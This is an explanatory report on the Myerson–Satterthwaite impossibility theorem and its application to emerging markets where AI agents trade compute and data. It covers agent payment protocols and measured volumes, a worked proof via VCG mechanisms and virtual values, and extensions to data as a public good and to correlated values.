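# The Myerson–Satterthwaite trade-off in markets where AI agents trade compute and data

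## AI agents as buyers and sellers, and the four properties wanted of their market

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how a market's rules affect what traders do. It concerns a market with one buyer, one seller and one object, where neither side knows what the object is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, in general, no trading rule for this market can simultaneously make every worthwhile trade happen, keep both sides honest, leave both willing to take part and run without a subsidy. In this report, the traders are AI agents, and the objects are compute (time on processors) and data.

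An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, including a payment account. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, treat agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact on behalf of human principals. The principal is the person or firm whose money the agent spends and who keeps what it buys. An agent training a model for one company might run short of processors and rent some from the agent of another company with idle machines. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine research agents that pay other organisations' agents for access to private data and simulators. They also imagine a robot's agent that pays for a summary of where other robots are, to judge whether the price offered for a job is fair.

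### What operators have announced and what analysts have measured

On 10 June 2026 Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for very small, very fast payments between agents by card or stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) lists more than 30 initial partners and gives the company's example of a merchant's agent that opens a web shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. In October the company showed a business owner giving her agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, expects such tools to lead to agents haggling over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

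The crypto exchange OKX opened a beta version of OKX AI, a marketplace for agents, on 30 June 2026. Developers list agents there with their services and prices, and agents can also post work, choose another agent to do it and pay on delivery, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Buyers pay for each call to a standard service. For larger jobs, a contract holds the buyer's money in escrow until the work arrives. One early seller, CoinAnk, charges per query for live market data, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. OKX's marketing chief, Haider Rafique, forecast a trillion-dollar market within five years, as PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports, but neither his forecast nor the launch-day announcements can show how much agents trade.

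Most of the trade that outsiders can measure runs over x402, an open payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and on which Mastercard's tool also builds. Hodge (2026) describes the payment process in *Who's Actually Paying?*. The buyer's software requests a resource, and the seller's server answers with a price and the web's old "Payment Required" code, 402. The buyer's software then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called the facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that developers load an agent's wallet with stablecoins and let it buy computing power, live web data and code tools without approving each purchase. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million such payments on Base, the blockchain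 that Coinbase incubated, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

That count greatly overstates the trade between independent parties. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets linked by a common funder or a pattern in their addresses. These payments may be fake, or they may be a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. The remaining 15% reached a wallet outside any identified group. The genuine trade was worth between about $188,000, the amount shown to have reached services in the protocol's public catalogue, and $20.3 million. Faking the entire count would cost only about $356,000 in network fees, all paid by the facilitators.

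Hodge, who works at the analytics firm TRM, started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over some sixteen months, looked like the work of agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge concedes that the test would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same fee, because it treats varying amounts as a mark of an agent. Other filters give different totals. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the adjusted x402 volume at about $15.0 million, while a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a press figure of $24 million for one month with roughly $3 million visible on the blockchain. The trade exists but is very small, and the headline counts are not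 a good measure of demand.

Buyers and sellers also bargain little so far. The seller's server sets a price, and the buyer's software pays it or goes elsewhere. The protocol has a variable-price option, but Ling and colleagues found that it was little used, and the 11 addresses advertising it had earned about $1,000 in total. The theorem still covers take-it-or-leave-it prices as fully as haggling, because they are also a trading rule.

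### One block of compute

Suppose one firm's agent has a block of compute to sell, such as a night's use of some processors, and another firm's agent wants it. The buyer's value, v, is what the block is worth to the buyer's principal. The seller's cost, c, is what the seller's principal gives up by selling it, including whatever else the machines could have earned that night. Both are private values, meaning that only the buyer knows v and only the seller knows c. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the two are independent, so the seller learns nothing about v from its own cost. Both sides know these odds.

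A further assumption is that both sides value money one for one, so a buyer that pays $50 for a block worth $70 is better off by exactly $20, however rich or poor its principal. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped this assumption and found cases in which efficient trade becomes possible. The even odds only keep the arithmetic short. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the 1983 set-up with any continuous, positive probability density over each side's range. The dollar amounts are large compared with payments of a few cents, but dividing every figure by a thousand would not change the proportions.

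The gains from trade are v − c when the block changes hands and zero when it does not. By symmetry, v exceeds c in half of all encounters, and when it does, the average gap is a third of the range, or $33.33. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be $16.67 per encounter. The price doesn't affect this figure because it only divides the gain between the buyer and seller.

A mechanism, or trading rule, uses the two sides' reports or offers to determine whether they trade and what payments are made. Posted prices and auctions are mechanisms. Haggling between two agents is also one, as long as each possible exchange of messages leads to a definite outcome.

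### Efficiency and honesty

A mechanism is efficient if trade happens whenever the buyer values the block more than the seller does, and only then. A buyer who values the block at $60 must get it from a seller who values it at $50, but not if those values are swapped. A posted price of $50 is not efficient, because a buyer who values the block at $45 will refuse to trade even if the seller values it at only $20, and the two sides forgo a gain of $25.

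An obvious repair is to have both sides report their values to a broker, a third party that applies the rule, and to trade at the midpoint of the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher. This is efficient if both reports are honest, but a buyer can gain by misreporting. Suppose a buyer with a value of $80 faces an honest seller. If the buyer reports $80, it gains $16 on average. If it reports $53.33, it misses some trades but pays less in the others, and its average gain rises to $21.33. Bidding below one's value, or asking above one's cost, to get a better price is called shading. A mechanism is incentive compatible if neither shading nor any other false report is better than reporting one's true value. The posted price of $50 is incentive compatible because a buyer with a value of $80 does best to accept it and a buyer with a value of $45 does best to refuse.

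A principal wants good trades and might not care whether its agent gets them honestly or by bluffing. The reason to require honesty is a result called the revelation principle. Any outcome that a bargaining procedure reaches in equilibrium, where each side's strategy is its best reply to the other's, can also be reached by a mechanism in which both sides simply report their values and do best by reporting them truthfully.

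In the x402 exchange, for example, the seller names a price p, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. The seller makes a sale with probability (100 − p)/100 and earns p − c when it does, where c is its cost, so its best price is (100 + c)/2, halfway between its cost and $100. A seller with a cost of $20 asks $60. Both sides could instead report their values to a broker, who calculates the same price from the seller's report and completes the sale if the buyer's reported value is at least that high. The seller has no reason to lie, because a false report could only get it a price that it could have named in the original procedure and chose not to. The buyer has no reason to lie either. For every pair of values, who gets the block and how much the buyer pays are the same as in the original procedure.

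The same construction works for any procedure. A broker takes the strategies that the two sides would have used and plays them according to their reports. An agent that lied would be telling its own representative to play badly, provided the broker uses the reports only as announced. People need not trade this way in practice, and the principle does not cover agents that fail to find their best replies. It is useful in proofs because if no truthful reporting rule has a certain set of properties, no negotiation protocol has them either, whether the agents exchange one message or ten thousand.

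In the seller's-offer example the two sides are not honest for equally strong reasons. The buyer's report never affects the price, so the truth is its best choice whatever the seller does. This is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The seller's honesty is best only on average, given the odds on v and an honest buyer, and this weaker condition is Bayesian incentive compatibility. Had the seller with a cost of $20 somehow known that the buyer's value was $90, it would have reported a cost of $80 and collected $90 instead of $60. The difference matters to a designer because Bayesian honesty depends on what each side believes about the other, and wrong beliefs, or a leak, can undo it. (The rule is also inefficient. Trade happens in a quarter of encounters, although it would be worthwhile in half.)

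### Willingness to take part, and who pays

Individual rationality requires that no trader expects to lose by taking part. The interim version applies this requirement when a trader knows its own value but not the other side's. The ex post version requires that the trader not regret taking part even after it knows both values.

In the earlier example, the broker posting a price of $50 could also charge the buyer a $5 fee for accepting it, whether or not the seller then agrees. A buyer with a value of $80 gains $30 before the fee if the seller's cost is $50 or less, which is an even chance. It therefore expects to gain $15 before the fee and $10 after it, so it accepts. Buyers with values below $60 expect to lose by accepting, so they decline and pay nothing. The rule is therefore individually rational for everyone at the interim stage. It is not individually rational ex post, because a buyer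 that accepts and then meets a seller with a cost of $70 pays the fee without getting a trade. A firm whose agent makes thousands of purchases a day may tolerate such losses, but a principal who checks each receipt may not.

Budget balance means that the mechanism needs no outside money. Ex post budget balance requires this in every trade, so a broker who collects $45 from the buyer and pays the seller $55 breaks it by coming up $10 short. If the broker just as often collects $55 and pays out $45, the budget still balances ex ante, or on average. Both versions allow a surplus, so the broker in the previous example may keep its $5. The version a market needs depends on who runs it. A broker with reserves can carry a loss from one trade to the next, but an escrow contract that holds only the buyer's deposit cannot pay the seller more than the buyer put in. The network fees that x402 facilitators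 cover, about a quarter of a cent per payment, are outside money of a sort, but they go to the blockchain and don't let the seller receive more than the buyer pays.

Any mechanism that meets the strict version of one of these conditions (dominant-strategy honesty, ex post participation, ex post budget balance) also meets the looser version. The strict versions are safer for someone building a market, because they don't depend on accurate beliefs, patience or credit. An impossibility result is stronger if it holds even for the looser versions, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's does. Even if a designer accepts honesty that is optimal only on average, traders who may regret a particular deal, and a broker who breaks even only over many trades, the designer still cannot have efficiency as well.

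## Why no trading rule can have all four properties

### What a buyer gains by shading

Under the midpoint rule, a buyer that valued the block at $80 did best to report $53.33 to an honest seller. Two-thirds of the true value is the best report for every buyer. Let the buyer's value be v and its report r. An honest seller's cost is below r with probability r/100, and trade then happens at a price halfway between r and that cost. Costs below r average r/2, so the price averages 3r/4. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

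(r/100) × (v − 3r/4).

An honest report, r = v, gives the buyer an expected gain of v²/400 dollars. A lower report reduces both the chance of trade and the price. The expected gain is highest where its derivative, (v − 3r/2)/100, equals zero, which is at r = 2v/3, and the gain there is v²/300. Reporting 2v/3 instead of v therefore adds v²/300 − v²/400 = v²/1200 dollars per encounter, or $5.33 for a buyer with a value of $80 and $8.33 for one with a value of $100.

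Even a very small lie is profitable. A buyer with a value of $80 that reports $79 saves 50 cents whenever the seller's cost is below $79, for an average gain of 39.5 cents. It loses trades with sellers whose costs are between $79 and $80, but it meets such a seller only once in a hundred encounters and would have gained about 25 cents from the trade, so the average loss is a quarter of a cent. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) makes the same argument about the owner of a piano, who gains by asking slightly more than it is worth to her. Sellers in the compute example likewise gain by overstating their costs, and one with a cost of $20 does best to ask an honest buyer for $46.67.

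When both sides shade, each must also allow for the other's shading. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an equilibrium, found by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, in which the block is sold only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, so the market loses trades with smaller gains. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes such losses to a mathematical impossibility rather than to a flaw in one design, so a better price formula would not remove them.

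A smaller example makes this plausible before the general proof. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), considers an object that costs the seller either $0 or $80 and is worth either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each side's two values equally likely. Trade is worthwhile in three of the four pairings. If the price is halfway between the reported cost and the reported value, a seller whose cost is $0 earns $30 on average by reporting it honestly and $45 by claiming a cost of $80.

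The broker could instead set a different price, y, when a $0 seller meets a $20 buyer. To treat the two sides alike, it would then set 100 − y when an $80 seller meets a $100 buyer, and keep the price at $50 when the two eager traders meet. The $0 seller earns (y + 50)/2 by being honest and (100 − y)/2 by claiming a cost of $80, so it gains nothing by lying only if y is at least $25. But the $20 buyer will not pay more than $20. Even at y = $20, the broker can keep the eager traders honest only by cancelling one in six of the trades between an eager trader and a reluctant one.

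### The theorem and its conditions

Parts of the impossibility were known before 1983. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, William Vickrey had shown in 1961 that no rule can be efficient and unsubsidised while making honesty a dominant strategy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet then required only Bayesian honesty and found efficient rules that balance their budgets. But under those rules, a trader that already knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. The remaining question was whether an efficient, unsubsidised rule with Bayesian honesty could also leave every trader willing to join.

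By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no trading mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational and free of outside subsidy all at once, under the following conditions. One seller has one indivisible good, and one buyer may want it. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent. Each has a positive probability density throughout its own interval, and the two intervals overlap by more than a single point. Both traders value money one for one and so are risk neutral, meaning that they are indifferent between a sure $10 and an even chance of $20 or nothing.

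The overlap matters because it means some pairs should not trade. If costs never exceeded $40 and values never fell below $60, every pair would be willing to trade at a posted price of $50. Risk neutrality also matters, because Garratt and Pycia found that strong enough risk aversion is one way to get efficient trade. The other conditions are used in the proof.

### The proof

The proof below, one of several, follows Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998), which derives the result by comparing every efficient rule with the VCG mechanism.

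The argument begins with how an honest buyer's payoff must change with its value under any incentive-compatible rule. Let q(v) be the probability that a buyer reporting v gets the block, and let U(v) be the expected payoff of an honest buyer with value v. If a buyer with a value of $81 reported $80, it would get the block as often as an honest $80 buyer and pay the same on average, but the block would be worth one dollar more to it. This comparison relies on independence, which makes the seller's likely cost the same whichever of the two buyers it faces. For the $81 buyer not to gain by reporting $80, U(81) must exceed U(80) by at least q(80) dollars. Likewise, for the $80 buyer not to gain by reporting $81, U(81) can exceed U(80) by at most q(81) dollars.

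Under an efficient rule, a buyer gets the block whenever the seller's cost is below its value, so q(80) is 0.80 and q(81) is 0.81. Going from $80 to $81 must raise the buyer's payoff by between 80 and 81 cents. As the step from one value to the next shrinks, the two limits meet, and the payoff rises at exactly the rate q(v):

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ q(x) dx.

Prices do not appear in this formula. Once a designer has decided who trades with whom, the honesty requirement determines every buyer's expected payoff except for the constant U(0), the payoff of a buyer with no use for the block. The same holds for sellers, whose expected payoff falls as their cost rises, at a rate equal to their chance of selling. Their constant is the payoff of a seller with a cost of $100. Economists call this payoff equivalence. Krishna and Perry prove it even when each trader's private information consists of many numbers,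 such as a separate value for each good.

For an efficient rule in the compute example, the formula gives U(v) = U(0) + v²/200. An honest buyer under the midpoint rule gets v²/400, which is exactly half the gain needed to make honesty worthwhile. By symmetry, the same is true for sellers.

The VCG mechanism pays the full amount. If the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, the block changes hands, the buyer pays the reported cost, and the seller receives the reported value. Otherwise no money moves. Suppose the buyer's value is $70, the seller's cost is $40, and both report honestly. The buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $70, so each gains $30. The buyer's report affects only whether it buys, not the $40 price, and it wants to buy whenever its value is above that price. Likewise, the seller's report affects only whether it sells at $70. Honesty is therefore a dominant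 strategy for both, and trade is efficient.

Krishna and Perry describe a VCG payment as the harm that a trader's presence does to everyone else. When the buyer takes the block, the seller gives up something worth $40, so the buyer pays $40. The buyer therefore weighs its own value against the seller's loss, as an efficient planner would. Under VCG payments, the buyer and the seller each gain $30, the entire gain from trade. Since the trade produces only $30 in total, the broker must supply the other $30.

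*The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) calculates this deficit for uniformly distributed values and costs. The deficit in each trade equals the gain from that trade, so in the compute example it averages $16.67 per encounter and reaches $100 when a buyer with a value of $100 meets a seller with a cost of zero.

No other efficient, truthful and voluntary rule is cheaper than VCG, because none leaves the traders with a lower expected payoff. Every efficient rule makes the same trades as VCG, so by payoff equivalence, a truthful one must give each side its expected VCG payoff plus a constant. For buyers, the constant is the payoff of a buyer with a value of zero, who gets exactly zero under VCG. That buyer would refuse to take part if another rule gave it less, so the constant can't be negative. The same is true for sellers, whose constant is set by a seller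 with a cost of $100.

Under VCG, the buyer and the seller each receive an average payoff of $16.67 per encounter, taken over all possible values. Together they receive $33.33, but trade creates only $16.67, so outside money has to cover the difference. Every efficient, truthful and voluntary rule for this example therefore needs an average subsidy of at least $16.67, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth.

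### What other intervals do to the deficit

The deficit equals the whole gain here because values and costs have the same range. If costs instead run from $0 to $100 and values from $50 to $150, even the most reluctant buyer, with a value of $50, can expect to gain from trading with lower-cost sellers. Krishna and Perry's general version of VCG recovers that gain through the payment rule. When trade occurs, the buyer pays the seller's cost or $50, whichever is higher, and the seller receives the buyer's value or $100, whichever is lower. The broker still loses about $27 per encounter on average, but the average gains from trade are now about $52. A market in which buyers usually value the good more than sellers therefore needs a smaller subsidy relative to its gains from trade.

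The proof also shows why the theorem requires densities without gaps. Payoff equivalence compares each trader with neighbours whose values are almost the same. In Myerson's example, a seller's cost is either $0 or $80, and this gap leaves some slack in how much traders must be paid. VCG would lose an average of $35 per encounter, which equals the whole gain from trade. But a broker could get honest and efficient trade for $5 by paying each eager trader just enough to make lying unprofitable. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another two-point example in which the slack is large enough for a posted price to be efficient without any subsidy.

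### Moving the deficit around

The proof concerns averages, so a broker with reserves who carries losses from one trade to the next will still be $16.67 short per encounter over the long run. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, explain why the two versions of budget balance are equivalent under Bayesian honesty. Any rule that breaks even on average can be converted, by changing only its payments, into one in which the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays in every encounter, and the traders expect to do no worse. They also note that collecting more from the buyer than the seller receives, and destroying the difference, makes no new pattern of trade possible for such rules.

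A designer with a subsidy can choose how unevenly to spend it. Le and colleagues keep honesty as a dominant strategy but require only interim participation. Their rule starts with VCG payments, then charges the buyer an extra amount if the seller's cost is below $50, and the seller an extra amount if the buyer's value is above $50. Each extra charge equals the difference from $50. Each side also gets a fixed refund of $12.50, which is its average extra charge. Neither side's report affects its own extra charge, so honesty remains the best choice.

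With a value of $70 and a cost of $40, the buyer pays $40 + $10 − $12.50 = $37.50, and the seller receives $70 − $20 + $12.50 = $62.50. The broker loses $25, compared with $30 under VCG. With a value of $100 and a cost of zero, it also loses $25, compared with $100 under VCG. The broker can never lose more than $25, but its average loss is still $16.67 because it now also loses money in some encounters that end without a trade. For example, when the value is $20 and the cost is $80, each side collects $12.50.

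Under the cap, traders can lose money. A seller with a cost of $90 that meets a buyer with a value of $80 makes no sale but pays $30 − $12.50 = $17.50. Sellers accept such losses in advance because the charge and the refund cancel on average, so the rule is individually rational only at the interim stage. Le and colleagues find that requiring both ex post participation and dominant-strategy honesty essentially forces the designer back to VCG, with its worst-case loss of $100. A designer who accepts Bayesian honesty instead can keep the loss at $16.67 in every encounter.

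The same deficit also appears in applied work. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, Su, Ju and colleagues (2025) wanted to let drivers exchange reserved charging sessions the next day. A driver with a reservation is then a potential seller, much like a firm with reserved processor time. VCG did not balance its budget in that market, and the paper proposes a posted price instead, which gives up any guarantee of efficiency.

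### The budget condition and virtual values

The comparison with VCG covers only efficient rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite's original proof gives a test that works for any rule, and so also identifies which inefficient rules are possible. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. Let G(c) and g(c) be the same for the seller's cost, and let p(v, c) be the probability that the rule makes this pair trade. A designer can find payments that make the rule truthful, voluntary and free of subsidy if and only if it meets two requirements. Buyers with higher values and sellers with lower costs must trade at least as often as others of their kind, and the rule must satisfy

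∫∫ { [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] − [c + G(c)/g(c)] } p(v, c) f(v) g(c) dv dc ≥ 0.

The first square bracket is the buyer's virtual value, and the second is the seller's virtual cost. The integral is the average of virtual value minus virtual cost over all encounters, counting pairs that don't trade as zero. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to any independent distributions, including those with gaps.

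Each virtual term is a true value or cost, adjusted for the extra payoff needed to keep other traders honest. If the designer lets buyers with a value of $69 trade slightly more often, this creates a gain but also makes a report of $69 more attractive to every buyer with a higher value. By payoff equivalence, all of those buyers must then get a higher payoff. There are 1 − F(69) of them for every f(69) buyers at $69, so the extra cost per buyer served is (1 − F(69))/f(69). In the compute example this is 100 − 69 = $31, and the virtual value is $69 − $31 = $38.

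Bulow and Roberts (1989) showed that virtual value is marginal revenue. Imagine a hundred buyers, one at each whole-dollar value from $1 to $100. At a price of $70, 31 of them buy and revenue is $2,170. Lowering the price to $69 brings in one more buyer, who pays $69, but the other 31 each pay a dollar less. Revenue therefore rises by $38, which is the new buyer's virtual value. A monopolist has to lower the price for its existing customers too because it can't tell who would have paid more, and a broker has the same problem.

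For sellers, the adjustment is added instead of subtracted. If sellers with a cost of $31 trade more often, every seller with a lower cost has more reason to claim $31, so the broker has to pay those sellers more to report their true costs. There are G(31) of them for every g(31) sellers at a cost of $31. In the example, this ratio adds $31 to the cost, so the virtual cost is $62.

When values and costs are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100, the virtual value is 2v − 100 and the virtual cost is 2c, so the difference is 2(v − c) − 100. A rule therefore passes the test only if the average gap between value and cost is at least $50 among the pairs that trade. An efficient rule fails because it makes every worthwhile trade, and the average gap across those trades is only $33.33. Its average virtual gain per trade is 2 × $33.33 − $100 = −$33.33. Since half of all encounters lead to trade,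 the integral is −$16.67, equal in size to the VCG deficit.

The two answers agree because the integral measures the same amount of money. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, for a rule without a subsidy, the integral equals the combined payoff of the most reluctant buyer and the most reluctant seller after all other traders have received enough to make them report honestly. Efficient trade would require those two to contribute $16.67 between them, and they would gain nothing by doing so.

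A posted price of $50 only just passes the test. The buyers who accept it have an average value of $75 and the sellers an average cost of $25, so the average gap is exactly $50. The average gap is also $50 in the exchange where the seller names a price. Efficient trade fails the test because it includes too many pairs with small gaps. A buyer with a value of $51 and a seller with a cost of $49 have $2 to gain from trading, but their virtual gain is 2 × $2 − $100, or −$96. Letting them trade adds very little to the gains but increases what traders with more to gain must be paid to stay honest.

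For an efficient rule the condition simplifies, and the smallest possible subsidy becomes

∫ (1 − F(t)) G(t) dt,

taken over the prices t at which the two intervals overlap. The expression inside the integral is the probability that the buyer values the block at more than t and the seller at less than t, so that both would accept a price of t. In the compute example it is (1 − t/100)(t/100), and the integral from 0 to 100 is again $16.67. A designer with estimates of the two distributions can use this formula to find the cost of efficient trade before building anything.

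### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that an unsubsidised rule must miss some worthwhile trades across all the pairs that might meet, but other trades can still go through. A seller with a cost of $10 and a buyer with a value of $90 will trade at a posted price of $50, and they will also trade under the midpoint rule even after both shade their offers. Which trades are missed depends on the rule.

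An operator's report that nearly all negotiations on its platform end in a deal would not refute the theorem, because most missed trades leave little trace. An agent that declines a $50 price because it values the block at $45 looks the same to the operator as one that has no use for the block. A convincing counterexample would have to include the traders' actual values and costs. If these showed that every worthwhile trade had happened without a subsidy, then either the market did not meet one of the theorem's conditions or the agents were not choosing their best replies.

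The theorem also does not establish how much is lost. The $16.67 in the example is the subsidy that efficiency would require, not the amount a market loses without it. Liu and colleagues have since shown that, for any independent distributions with finite expected gains, the best rule that is honest, voluntary and unsubsidised secures at least half of the first-best gains. They also construct distributions for which the best rule secures barely more than half, so no higher guarantee is possible.

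## Checking whether the theorem applies to compute and to data

Several of the theorem's conditions depend on the good being traded. It must be a single indivisible item with one owner, the seller's cost and the buyer's value must be independent and have overlapping ranges, and each trader must know what the item is worth to them. Compute usually comes close to meeting these conditions. Data often fails at least one, but that alone does not make efficient trade possible.

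### Overlapping costs and values

Idle processors could run one of their owner's own jobs early or serve a better offer that arrives later, so renting them out can cost the owner more than electricity. Only the seller's agent knows how long its queue is and how urgent the jobs in it are. Buyers' values vary at least as widely. The theorem applies because some sellers' costs exceed some buyers' values, and neither side can tell whether this is true of its own trade.

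How much the theorem matters depends on how widely costs vary. Suppose everyone knows that the machines have no other use, so the seller's private cost is only electricity and wear, anywhere from $0 to $20. If values still run from $0 to $100, efficient trade needs an average subsidy of $8.67 per encounter, while the gains from trade average $40.67. In the running example, the subsidy was as large as the gains. The theorem also requires private information on both sides. If everyone knew that the cost was exactly $10, no subsidy would be necessary, because a broker could post a price of $10 and every buyer with a higher value would accept it.

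Compute is also easier to divide than the theorem assumes, since agents can trade it by the processor-second. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) notes that efficient trade may be possible when traders can vary the quantity, but remains impossible in some cases. Divisibility does not help when a training job needs every processor in the block at once.

### Data that costs nothing to copy

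A seller of data still has the data after the sale. If copying is free and the buyer's use does the seller no harm, the seller's cost is zero and everyone knows it. It is then efficient to give a copy to every agent that has any use for it. At a posted price of zero, all of these agents take a copy, no agent gains by lying or loses by taking part, and no subsidy is needed. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient trade in this case.

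A seller would not choose a price of zero. If buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a seller with no costs earns the most by charging $50, which is ordinary monopoly pricing. The half of buyers who refuse have an average value of $25, so the market loses $12.50 of a possible $50 in gains, averaged over all buyers. A platform could recover the loss by forcing the price down to zero, but sales would then bring in no money to pay for making the data.

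Paying for the data is a public-good problem. Each agent can use a public good without leaving less for the others, and the good is excludable if the provider can keep out those who do not pay. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) lists access to databases as an excludable public good, along with anything digital that the provider can stop people from copying.

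Suppose a dataset has many potential buyers and would cost $16 per potential buyer to make. It is worth $50 to the average buyer, so it is worth making. A $20 fee just covers the cost, because 80% of buyers pay it, which raises $16 per potential buyer. The fee excludes buyers who value the dataset at less than $20, but this loses only $2 of value per potential buyer. Norman proves that, as the number of buyers grows, a fixed fee gets arbitrarily close to the best that any voluntary, self-financing rule can achieve. Honesty is also a dominant strategy under the fee, and the budget balances ex post. But no fee in this example raises more than $25 per potential buyer, so a dataset that cost $30 per potential buyer would not be made, even though it would be worth $50 to the average buyer.

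The fee stops working if buyers can pass copies on, because an agent then gets the data whether or not it contributes. Its only reason to report a high value is that the report might decide whether the dataset is made, and with many buyers a single report almost never does. Under the budget test from the proof, the buyers' virtual values, 2v − 100, must average at least $16 to pay for the dataset. Across all buyers they average zero, so without exclusion a large group almost never makes the dataset. A provider that can exclude buyers drops the half with negative virtual values. Those buyers then count as zero, which raises the average to $25, the same ceiling as before.

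Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general version of this for a yes-or-no decision that every agent must accept. When private values are independent, the probability that the group reaches an efficient "yes" goes to zero as it grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

In the example, the dataset's total cost grows with the number of buyers. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, instead kept the cost independent of that number and found that provision approaches the efficient level as the group grows, provided the efficient level is bounded. Norman explains that the contribution needed from each agent then shrinks faster than that agent's chance of changing the decision. A traffic log that one firm records once and thousands of agents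 can use fits Hellwig's case. A shared test set that needs new examples for each additional firm whose tasks it covers is closer to Mailath and Postlewaite's.

All of this assumes that selling the data does the seller no harm. A delivery firm that sells its route records to a competitor's agent may lose customers, and a hospital that sells patient records risks a breach of privacy. If only the seller can judge the harm, its cost is private information even when copying the data costs almost nothing. Where that cost may exceed the data's value to the buyer, the theorem applies to data as it does to compute. The seller also has the usual reason to exaggerate, since a buyer cannot easily tell whether the seller really fears losing customers or is just bargaining.

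### Correlated values and side bets

Compute probably violates the condition that values and costs are independent. When processors are scarce everywhere, a block of compute is worth more to buyers, and the seller could also earn more by renting it to someone else. *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) proves that certain kinds of correlation between two traders' values can make efficient bargaining possible.

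In Myerson's example, the seller's cost is $0 or $80 and the buyer's value is $20 or $100. Suppose the price is still halfway between their reports, but low costs tend to go with low values. A $0 seller then has a 60% chance of meeting a $20 buyer, and an $80 seller has a 60% chance of meeting a $100 buyer. The $0 seller earns $26 on average by reporting its true cost and $36 by claiming a cost of $80.

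The broker can cancel this $10 advantage with a side bet. Any seller that reports $80 must also bet on the buyer's report, winning $20 if the buyer reports $100 and paying $30 if it reports $20. A real $80 seller breaks even on average, because it has a 60% chance of winning $20 and a 40% chance of losing $30. A $0 seller that reports $80 wins only 40% of the time, so it loses $10 on average. Buyers that report $20 make the same kind of bet on the seller's cost. Trade is now efficient, honesty is a best reply, every trader expects to gain, and the broker breaks even on average. But when an $80 seller meets a $20 buyer, they do not trade and each pays the broker $30, so the rule is individually rational only at the interim stage.

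The bets must be larger when the correlation is weaker, because the two kinds of seller disagree less about the odds. If the 60% falls to 51%, a seller that reports $80 must risk about $370 to win about $355, on a block worth at most $100. At 50.1%, it must risk about $3,745.

The broker must also know the probabilities almost exactly. Suppose it sets the bets for 51% but the values are really independent. An honest $80 seller then loses $7.25 on the average bet and gains only $5 from trade, so it won't take part. A $0 seller can once again profit from lying.

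Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, write out McAfee and Reny's rule for values that vary continuously. If the buyer and seller trade, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, so honesty is the seller's dominant strategy. For the buyer, let P be the probability that the seller's cost is below the buyer's report, and let D be the rate at which P falls as the buyer's true value rises with its report fixed. A buyer that fails to trade pays a charge of P²/D, and one that trades pays its report minus a discount of P(1 − P)/D. For an honest buyer, the charge and the discount cancel on average, so the seller gets all of the expected gains. As the values approach independence, D goes to zero and both the charge and the discount grow without limit.

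The same paper simulates an extended version of the rule in a market with two buyers and two sellers. A buyer that failed to trade lost 43% of the whole market's average gains, and in the worst case the rule needed outside money equal to 1.4 times those gains. A simple auction in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks would have missed only about 8% of the gains, without such losses or deficits.

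Limits on payments further weaken the case for side bets. Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, showed that if payments cannot exceed some maximum, the impossibility result still holds under a small amount of correlation. An agent with a capped wallet faces such a maximum.

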